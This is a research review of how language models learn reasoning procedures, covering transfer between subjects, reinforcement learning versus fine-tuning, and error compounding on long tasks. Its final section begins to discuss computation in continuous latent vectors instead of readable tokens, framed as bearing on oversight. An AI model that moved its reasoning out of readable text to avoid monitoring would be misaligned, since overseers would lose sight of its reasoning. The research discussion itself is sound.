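In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. A method that adjusts fewer than 5 percent of the parameters worked about as well, which suggests that the model was learning a way of working more than facts.

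They then took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, in percent.

| Training solutions | Accuracy | Lost, compared with correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 | 9.6 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 | |
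| Only solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 3.2 |
| Half the digits random | 64.2 | 2.1 |
| 70 percent of the digits random | 62.0 | 4.3 |
| All the digits random | 2.7 | 63.6 |
| No sentences with words like "wait" | 63.0 | 3.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 10.2 |
| All thinking steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | 21.8 |

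Training on sensible steps in the wrong order removed the whole benefit, while wrong answers and many wrong digits did little harm. Answer length can't explain the loss, because the models trained on shuffled steps wrote longer answers than the model trained on intact ones. More than 92 percent of the shuffled models' answers opened with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

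The paper's claim that structure matters and content doesn't is slightly overstated. When 70 percent of the digits are random, the original digit still appears in each position 37 percent of the time (a random digit is sometimes right by luck), compared with 7 percent for each wrong digit. The original digit is still the best guess, so training may have averaged out the noise. When all the digits are random, they give no information about the original ones, and accuracy collapses. The smaller differences are also shaky, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and three of them account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost to wrong answers.

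These results are compatible with the maze experiments, in which traces from other mazes helped. Each of those traces was one coherent search, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems within one solution. Both results fit the idea that a model learns how one step leads to the next. All the tests in the table are in mathematics, so they can't show whether what the model learned works in other subjects.

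### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 published reasoning models. Most models that had improved in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere, and training method predicted transfer better than size or architecture. Gains from reinforcement learning transferred to other subjects more often, while supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The team then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone with each method and saw the same pattern.

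In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model and on Gemma-3-12B-IT, using 48,000 problems from the same collection. The table shows scores before and after training on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
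| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA (medicine) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
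| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Qwen's gains in science, programming and planning are what we would expect from a shared procedure, but the planning gain depends heavily on the set-up. The two teams tested the same untrained model and got 10.7 and 54.3 percent, while their trained models scored almost the same as each other. Most of the 55-point gain in the first column therefore probably comes from how the test was run or the form of the answers.

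Gemma is a useful comparison because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions and it had less to learn about answer format. Its scores in science and planning fell, but its mathematics scores rose by only two or three points, so there was little improvement to carry over to other subjects. The medical test is weaker evidence about chains of thought than it seems, because in Cheng and colleagues' version the model writes nothing and the software only checks which option has the highest probability under the model.

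Some apparent losses also come from answer format. HaluEval asks for "yes" or "no", and both models scored exactly zero after supervised fine-tuning, although random guessing would get about half the questions right. On ToolUse, one trained Qwen model issued the correct call, then invented the tool's reply and repeated the call, which the marking program counted as a failure.

### Why the results disagree

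Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training on mathematics makes a model more likely to choose strategies that solve mathematics problems, and this shift spreads to any question the model treats as similar. Whether the shift helps depends on which strategies the new question needs.

In the simplest version of the theory, training keeps the strategies that the mathematics problems support most and drops the others, without changing the relative proportions of those it keeps. Suppose that on one type of science question, a base model estimates the answer 50 percent of the time, works backwards from the options 30 percent of the time, and simulates the process 20 percent of the time, and that only working backwards succeeds. If training on mathematics keeps estimating and working backwards, the success rate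 rises from 30 percent to 30/80, or 37.5 percent. If it keeps estimating and simulating, the rate falls to zero.

This explains why two models with different starting habits can respond to the same problems in opposite ways. It also explains why supervised fine-tuning does more damage than reinforcement learning, which reinforces every strategy that works rather than only those in the demonstrations. To test this, the team compared 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. The theory relies on strong simplifications, such as assuming that training problems have no features in common, and the strategy counts depend on how another language model sorted the solutions.

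On this account, mathematics and science can share a strategy such as working backwards. This is more sharing than the many-skills view requires, but less than if one procedure handled every subject. Reasoning does transfer between subjects, but unevenly.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between the training methods in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, which tested calculation, enumeration, simulation, recall of facts and error-checking separately. Reinforcement learning left models fairly balanced across the five skills, while supervised fine-tuning often improved one or two and pushed others below their starting level.

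Fine-tuning can also teach a model the form of an answer without the judgement needed to reach it. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of true theorems it recognized as true fell from 27 percent to zero when it was prompted in the style of its training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid counterexamples then raised the share to 65 percent, even though every statement in that training was also false.

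### Four subjects, each on its own

Most transfer experiments start from mathematics, which is common in pretraining data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects in turn. The logic problems were of the "knights and knaves" type, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. The puzzles came in 36 kinds. The table shows the gain on each test in percentage points.

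| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics had little effect on logic. Training on logic raised the logic score to 97.7 percent, while training on any other subject left it at 33 percent or lower.

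This result is some evidence against the hypothesis that models learn a general procedure. Knights-and-knaves problems require hardly any knowledge, since the prompt states all the rules. A good way to solve them is to assume that one speaker is truthful, work out the consequences, and start again if they contradict each other. Mathematicians often use the same method, so a model that had learned it in a general form from mathematics should have applied it here. A small model trained on 5,000 problems may not have learned it in that form, but larger models with more varied training might.

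Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen plenty of mathematics in pretraining but few puzzles, so any further training could bring out its mathematical ability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) support this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where the same base model scored 71 percent on the same mathematics test before any further training. In the table above, the model starts at around 40 percent and never gets past 66. Much of the "transfer" into mathematics may therefore be an ability the model already had, which a different prompt or marking program would have revealed at the start.

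The science column has a similar problem. All four runs began at about 10 percent on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to answer in the expected form. After mathematics training it scored only 19.6 percent.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, raised mathematics and programming scores nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Gains on open-ended tasks depended much more on the training material. Either the training improved something very general, or the models could already do the mathematics and the training only made them more likely to use that ability.

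### New procedures or more frequent ones

That choice is central to a debate about reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find, a model that improves in five subjects may have had five separate skills before training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, set off the debate by counting the problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but base models caught up when given many, and solved most of what the trained models could with 128 or 1,024 attempts. For example, in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short period of training enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve 29 school mathematics problems it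 had previously got wrong, but the model from before this training also solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues found that the result depends on the test. These are their figures for Qwen before and after training on mathematics, in percent:

| Test | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
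| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Large values of k make this a poor measure of reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64 percent of the time. The drop on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, on which the base model had produced four correct answers in 2,048 attempts. GPQA questions have four options, so it is unsurprising that the base model solved every one within 1,024 attempts.

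BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is much harder to solve by luck. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before it was trained on mathematics and succeeded in 749 of 1,024 afterwards. This is a striking example of transfer between subjects, although failed attempts alone can't rule out that Gemma could already solve the problem on rare occasions.

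The line between learning new skills and getting more reliable at old ones is blurry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already do, which lets it combine them into long solutions it didn't have before. If a solution takes twenty steps, raising the model's reliability on each step from 50 to 90 percent raises its success rate from about one in a million to one in eight, because errors compound. Training changes only the model's reliability, but no realistic amount of sampling from the untrained model would have found the solution.

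### Two opening words

Some models solve many more problems when only the start of their answer is changed. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had also raised the probability of this opening from 14 to 65 percent. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

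Longer answers do not fully explain the advantage of "Okay". Some other openings led to answers about twice as long as those starting with "Okay", but scored worse than no fixed opening. "Okay" also kept its advantage when the researchers cut all the answers off at the same length.

On harder problems, changing only the opening recovers just part of the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Starting the base model's answer with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of that gain. They then let the base model write the answer, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This recovered about 90 percent of the gain, though the replaced tokens made up only 4 percent of the text. Inserting words like "wait" according to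 fixed rules did not have the same effect.

So the base model could already carry out most of the steps but had trouble choosing which to take next. Training improved the policy, in the sense used earlier in this report, and left the rest mostly unchanged. However, four percent of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, which is enough to convey a good deal about how to solve the problem.

### Procedures that the base model lacked

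In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can build anything new, using a model whose training data they fully controlled. They pretrained a small transformer on rewriting strings of letters by fixed rules. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and many strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit.

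On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model failed in all of its 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that never appeared in its training data, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused them across problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers worked less well, because those answers also contained invalid shortcuts that happened to end in the right letter.

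The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits, using made-up names for the operations so the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them. The model learned the two shortcuts that the training problems required and applied them to new variables. It also applied a third shortcut, which was neither demonstrated nor required in training, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

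These experiments largely rule out prior exposure as an explanation, and the 256-token limit rules out longer answers. They show that reinforcement learning created a procedure. But the procedure combines several steps into one, so each token covers more of the computation and the chain gets shorter, which is almost the opposite of applying a small rule many times. The third shortcut also closely resembles the other two, so this transfer is much narrower than transfer between mathematics and law.

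There is less evidence from inside larger models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. Training may have created these features, or the model may now more often write the kind of text that activates them. Researchers disagree less about supervised training. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that even researchers who think reinforcement learning doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve agree that training on a stronger teacher's solutions does.

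### Which training texts the procedures come from

If base models already contain much of the procedure, they must have learned it from their training texts. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the source using influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from question to question. For simple mathematical questions, the influential documents usually lacked the answer but tended to demonstrate the method, with formulas or code, and the same document was often influential for many questions of the same type.

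This was the first fairly direct sign that models learn methods from text separately from facts. But influence functions are approximations, and the influence was shared among questions of one type, such as finding the slope of a line, so we can't tell from this whether a document about slopes helps with anything else.

Editing the training data gives stronger evidence about causes. In the last part of Olmo's pretraining, 83 percent of the machine-written reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample and trained the model again. Before the change, the model scored 2.4 percent on MATH500 when its answers started with "Chicken", because it would invent problems about chicken nuggets. Afterwards it scored 37.2 percent, about the same as with "Okay". The researchers also compared the model's internal states with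 those for its training documents, and found that the most effective openings moved the model towards these reasoning examples rather than ordinary web text.

In any experiment that uses a recent base model, the model may already have trained on many chains of thought, so its reasoning before the experiment's own training may partly imitate that of earlier reasoning models. When practice in one subject improves its performance in another, the model may simply be switching to a style of work it had already learned from examples in both.

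The string-rewriting experiments suggest what kind of pretraining text helps. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often reductions followed one another in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning later produced shortcuts only if the model had seen reductions in long runs. A model that had seen just as many reductions, but scattered among other moves, developed hardly any. The model needed examples of steps leading towards a goal as well as knowledge of the individual steps.

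### Abstract computation before language

Another way to rule out prior exposure is to teach the model a procedure before it has seen any subject. In 2025, Michael Hu and colleagues trained transformers on artificial languages, such as strings of nested brackets, before training them on English. A model with a billion parameters then predicted English as accurately as one without this earlier training, using about a third fewer tokens in total. Attention heads that formed during the bracket stage remained important for handling grammar.

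In 2026, Liangze Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to sequences produced by simple algorithms. They found that training on a small amount of this data first also made models learn code and mathematics more efficiently. The sequences have no subject matter, so the model can't be recalling facts from them. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text avoids most problems with answer format and length.

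However, the skill that carries over may be quite basic. To match a closing bracket to its opening one, a model must keep track of earlier items and find the right one again, which is useful in almost any text. This skill is a shared part of the step function, but a good policy for choosing steps would need much more. These studies mainly measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether a model trained first on abstract computation would carry a chain of thought from one subject to another more easily.

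## What deployed reasoning models do with long chains

The transfer experiments used fairly small models and usually trained them on one subject at a time. AI companies train their best models on far more varied material. Outsiders rarely know exactly what that material is, but they can observe which problems benefit from a chain of thought, how long a model can follow a known method before making a mistake, and how wide a range of work the best models can do.

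### Where a chain of thought helps

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought in three models from 2024 that have no built-in reasoning phase. On most tests, the models could write at most 32 tokens for a direct answer and 2,048 with a chain. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with a chain.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
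|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |

The gains on mathematics are very large, while those on MMLU and ARC are close to zero. Sprague and colleagues had found much the same in 2024, when they reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models themselves. They traced 95 percent of the gain on MMLU to items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

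Kurtulush explains the pattern by giving each test a complexity class, with mathematics as "P-complete", programming in L, and MMLU and ARC in TC0. These labels don't really work, because a complexity class contains problems with inputs of every length, whereas a shallow circuit could store the answers to 800 test questions. GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, and if each step adds or multiplies by a known number, a shallow network can merge the steps in pairs, as it can with cup swaps. The theorem behind the study, which Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 without relying on any conjecture, limits what one pass can do. But for these models it applies only to prompts longer than 10^(10^34) tokens, so Kurtulush treats it as motivation and not as a prediction.

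MMLU and ARC also mostly test knowledge. Someone who doesn't know which acid is in vinegar can't find out by writing down steps, so the lack of a gain may have more to do with recall than with shallow computation. The ARC scores leave little room for improvement, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

Sorting the problems within one test by their number of steps gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the labels. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K, in percent:

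| Calculation steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |

The last column covers only 14 problems, but MATH shows the same trend. This is what we would expect if one pass can do only limited serial work. (Kurtulush gives a similar breakdown for HumanEval, but it implies an overall score of about 16 percent for direct answers, not 62.2, so something has gone wrong there.)

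The gain from a chain also remained when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems, so the models probably had not memorized the answers. They could still have learned a separate method for each type of word problem, since the types stayed the same.

This doesn't mean that chain of thought is useful only for mathematics. A fair test in law would supply the relevant statutes and ask a question that takes several steps to answer, rather than asking what a statute says.

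### A small error rate and a long task

If a chain helps because it lets a model take many steps, the next concern is how many it can take without a mistake. As in the earlier fifteen-step example, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the length at which a model succeeds half the time:

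H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent per step, 693 at 0.1 percent, and about 6,930 at 0.01 percent. So a model that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step can handle tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution.

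| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A model with a flawless method and a 1 percent error rate would therefore seem to fall apart somewhere between five and ten disks.

### The Illusion of Thinking

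In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported such a collapse in reasoning models given the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in increasing sizes. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

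*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but choosing each one is trivial. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the same kinds of model wrote a correct one nearly every time, in under 5,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) notes that critics also found that some of Apple's puzzles were impossible or badly defined.

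Apple's revised paper accepts part of this criticism. It drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the largest versions of River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people in a small boat. But it reports that the models didn't run out of output tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Accuracy still collapsed when the models always chose the most probable token.

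The program for 15 disks isn't strong evidence of a general procedure, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise. But a model's failure to write out 255 moves is also poor evidence that it lacks the method.

However, compounding errors can't explain everything Apple found. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5 percent per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46 percent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after more than 100 moves with ten, so its error rate must have depended on the size of the puzzle. Random slips also wouldn't make the chains shorter. The shortening looks more like the result of a poor policy, in which the models stop working through the moves.

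### Why errors aren't independent

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose one reason for error rates to grow with length. At each step of a repetitive task, attention should pick out a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to many irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, they derive the accuracy

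a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The parameter r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Here is how that compares with a fixed error rate when both give 50 percent at length 100:

| Length | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
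| Accumulating noise, q = 2 | over 99.9% | 94% | 50% | 16% | 4% |

The second curve stays near 100 percent and then drops quickly, which is closer to what Apple saw. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The formula fitted most of the tasks well, including a Tower of Hanoi task in which the prompt supplied the algorithm and the disks had scrambled labels. But a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many gradual declines, so the good fit only modestly supports their account of attention.

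The formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. Its accuracy varied erratically with length, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it was using different methods for different lengths. When they prompted it to follow one digit-by-digit method, its errors fit the formula again. If they are right, a strong reasoning model had no single procedure even for addition, though it could follow one given in the prompt. They also found that labelling each digit with its place made the smaller Gemini model better at multiplication than the larger one with an ordinary prompt. The signposts in small models' chains helped in a similar way.

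Errors can also cluster on particular steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces swap places. The models were given the solution method and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

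Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can lead it to make more. They had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, and when they planted wrong totals in the conversation, later answers got worse. Larger models were just as vulnerable. But Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer weren't affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

### From hundreds of steps to a million

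Models could also complete many more steps in a single response with chains of thought. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six without a chain. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. But sums are easy to split into parallel parts, so the task is a better test of accuracy over a long list than of serial depth.

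Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without a single wrong move, five months after Apple's paper. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a long reasoning phase. Each call to the model received the method, the latest move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and the required lead is k votes, the chance of getting all s steps right is at least

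(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With one error in 1,000, this comes to 99.9 percent for the whole million-move puzzle. Without voting, the chance would be about 10^−456.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. On the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2's most common answer was wrong. With 15 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 255 moves, and Pushkin and Abbé's voting method never solved it. When they had the model look eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, the method succeeded in all 50 runs. The models Apple tested had typically failed this puzzle with four pieces on each side.

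So the 2025 failures did not mark a fixed limit on how many steps of a procedure a language model can execute. But in both demonstrations, the researchers supplied the method and ordinary software carried the state from one call to the next. The model only had to produce a good next step in each call, as with the sliding window that made Gemini universal.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model do more of the bookkeeping. They asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code and has no known shortcut. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On one service, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs produced no code, so the overall success rate was 20 percent, but some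 of those 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

The model's success rate collapsed when the software removed its earlier reasoning from the context. The model also failed, usually within the first 24 calls, when the researchers moved that reasoning word for word into its visible messages. So the model relied on its earlier reasoning, but only when the text stayed in its usual place. Some failures also followed a pattern. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 straight to round 48, which is an error in control flow rather than arithmetic.

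### Long tasks that aren't deep

In practical tasks, the model must also decide what to do. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (July 2026), the best model completed 13 of 46 long command-line tasks. But a task can be long without being serial. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's work (the number of operations it takes) from its depth (the number of turns that must happen in order because the model has to read the result of one before it can choose the next).

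Researchers estimated each task's depth by telling models how many turns they had and finding the smallest number that was enough. In four existing collections of machine-made tasks, models could finish 94 percent of the solvable ones within three turns. Many tasks that seemed long were therefore mostly wide, meaning that much of the work could be done in parallel, as in summing 1,024 numbers.

The researchers then built 105 deeper tasks, in which each stage depends on the one before and includes a step where the usual approach fails. None of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed even half of them. Compounding probably explains some of the failures, since a model must pass each stage 89 percent of the time to get through six stages half the time. The tasks also use uncommon software, so some failures may reflect missing knowledge as well as a weak policy.

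### How broad the ability is

A model that executes a given method well may still be unable to find methods itself in many subjects. The mathematical results of 2026 are the most impressive evidence that models can find them. The unit distance problem is to place n points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. In May, an OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called this the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

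According to OpenAI, the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model. That makes it more relevant here than a proof from a system built only for geometry, because the same weights are also used for other subjects. But a general-purpose model may still have had extensive specialized training in mathematics.

Others could also check the result. By July, the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and others could check that too. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The many-skills view also predicts rapid progress on checkable problems like these.

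Measurements of task length have a similar bias. The evaluation organization METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had said that its existing tasks covered skills for research or software engineering, and that the newest models could do all but relatively few of them.

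A longer horizon needn't mean broader ability. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human work, a horizon of one hour corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2 percent per minute, and a horizon of 27 hours to about 0.04 percent. A model could improve that much by getting more reliable at software, without getting any better at law.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap would be easy to explain if models learn a separate skill wherever training can reward it, but a shared procedure could produce it too. Trying a step, checking it and going back if it fails works best when checking is easy, and a model planning a company's strategy may have no way to tell that a step was wrong. METR also found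 that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Apple's puzzle results show the same ambiguity on a small scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four moves in a version of River Crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the model had probably seen fewer of them. But River Crossing also offers more choices at each step, which would make it harder even for a model that uses one general procedure for both puzzles.

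The length of a chain also doesn't show whether a model has learned a general procedure or is relying on very broad practice. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that length often depends more on how close a problem is to the training data than on how much computation the problem needs. To separate procedure from practice, researchers need problems they know are unlike anything in training. Abdulsalam and colleagues could construct such problems for their small transformer because they had written its training data. Outsiders can't tell which problems would qualify for a model trained on much of the internet and on private collections of problems.

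## Whether the serial work must stay in readable tokens, and what follows for oversight

A model can carry out a long computation without writing it out as text. In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can get back to the first only through a written token, but engineers can build other routes. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token, starting each round from the hidden vectors the previous round produced. A recurrent layer keeps a hidden state and updates it at every position in the text. In continuous latent thought, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input without choosing a word. The best-known example is Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta.

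A continuous thought vector can carry far more information than a token. For example, a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds up to 65,536 bits, while a token holds about 17. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a continuous thought can therefore, in principle, represent several possible next steps at once.

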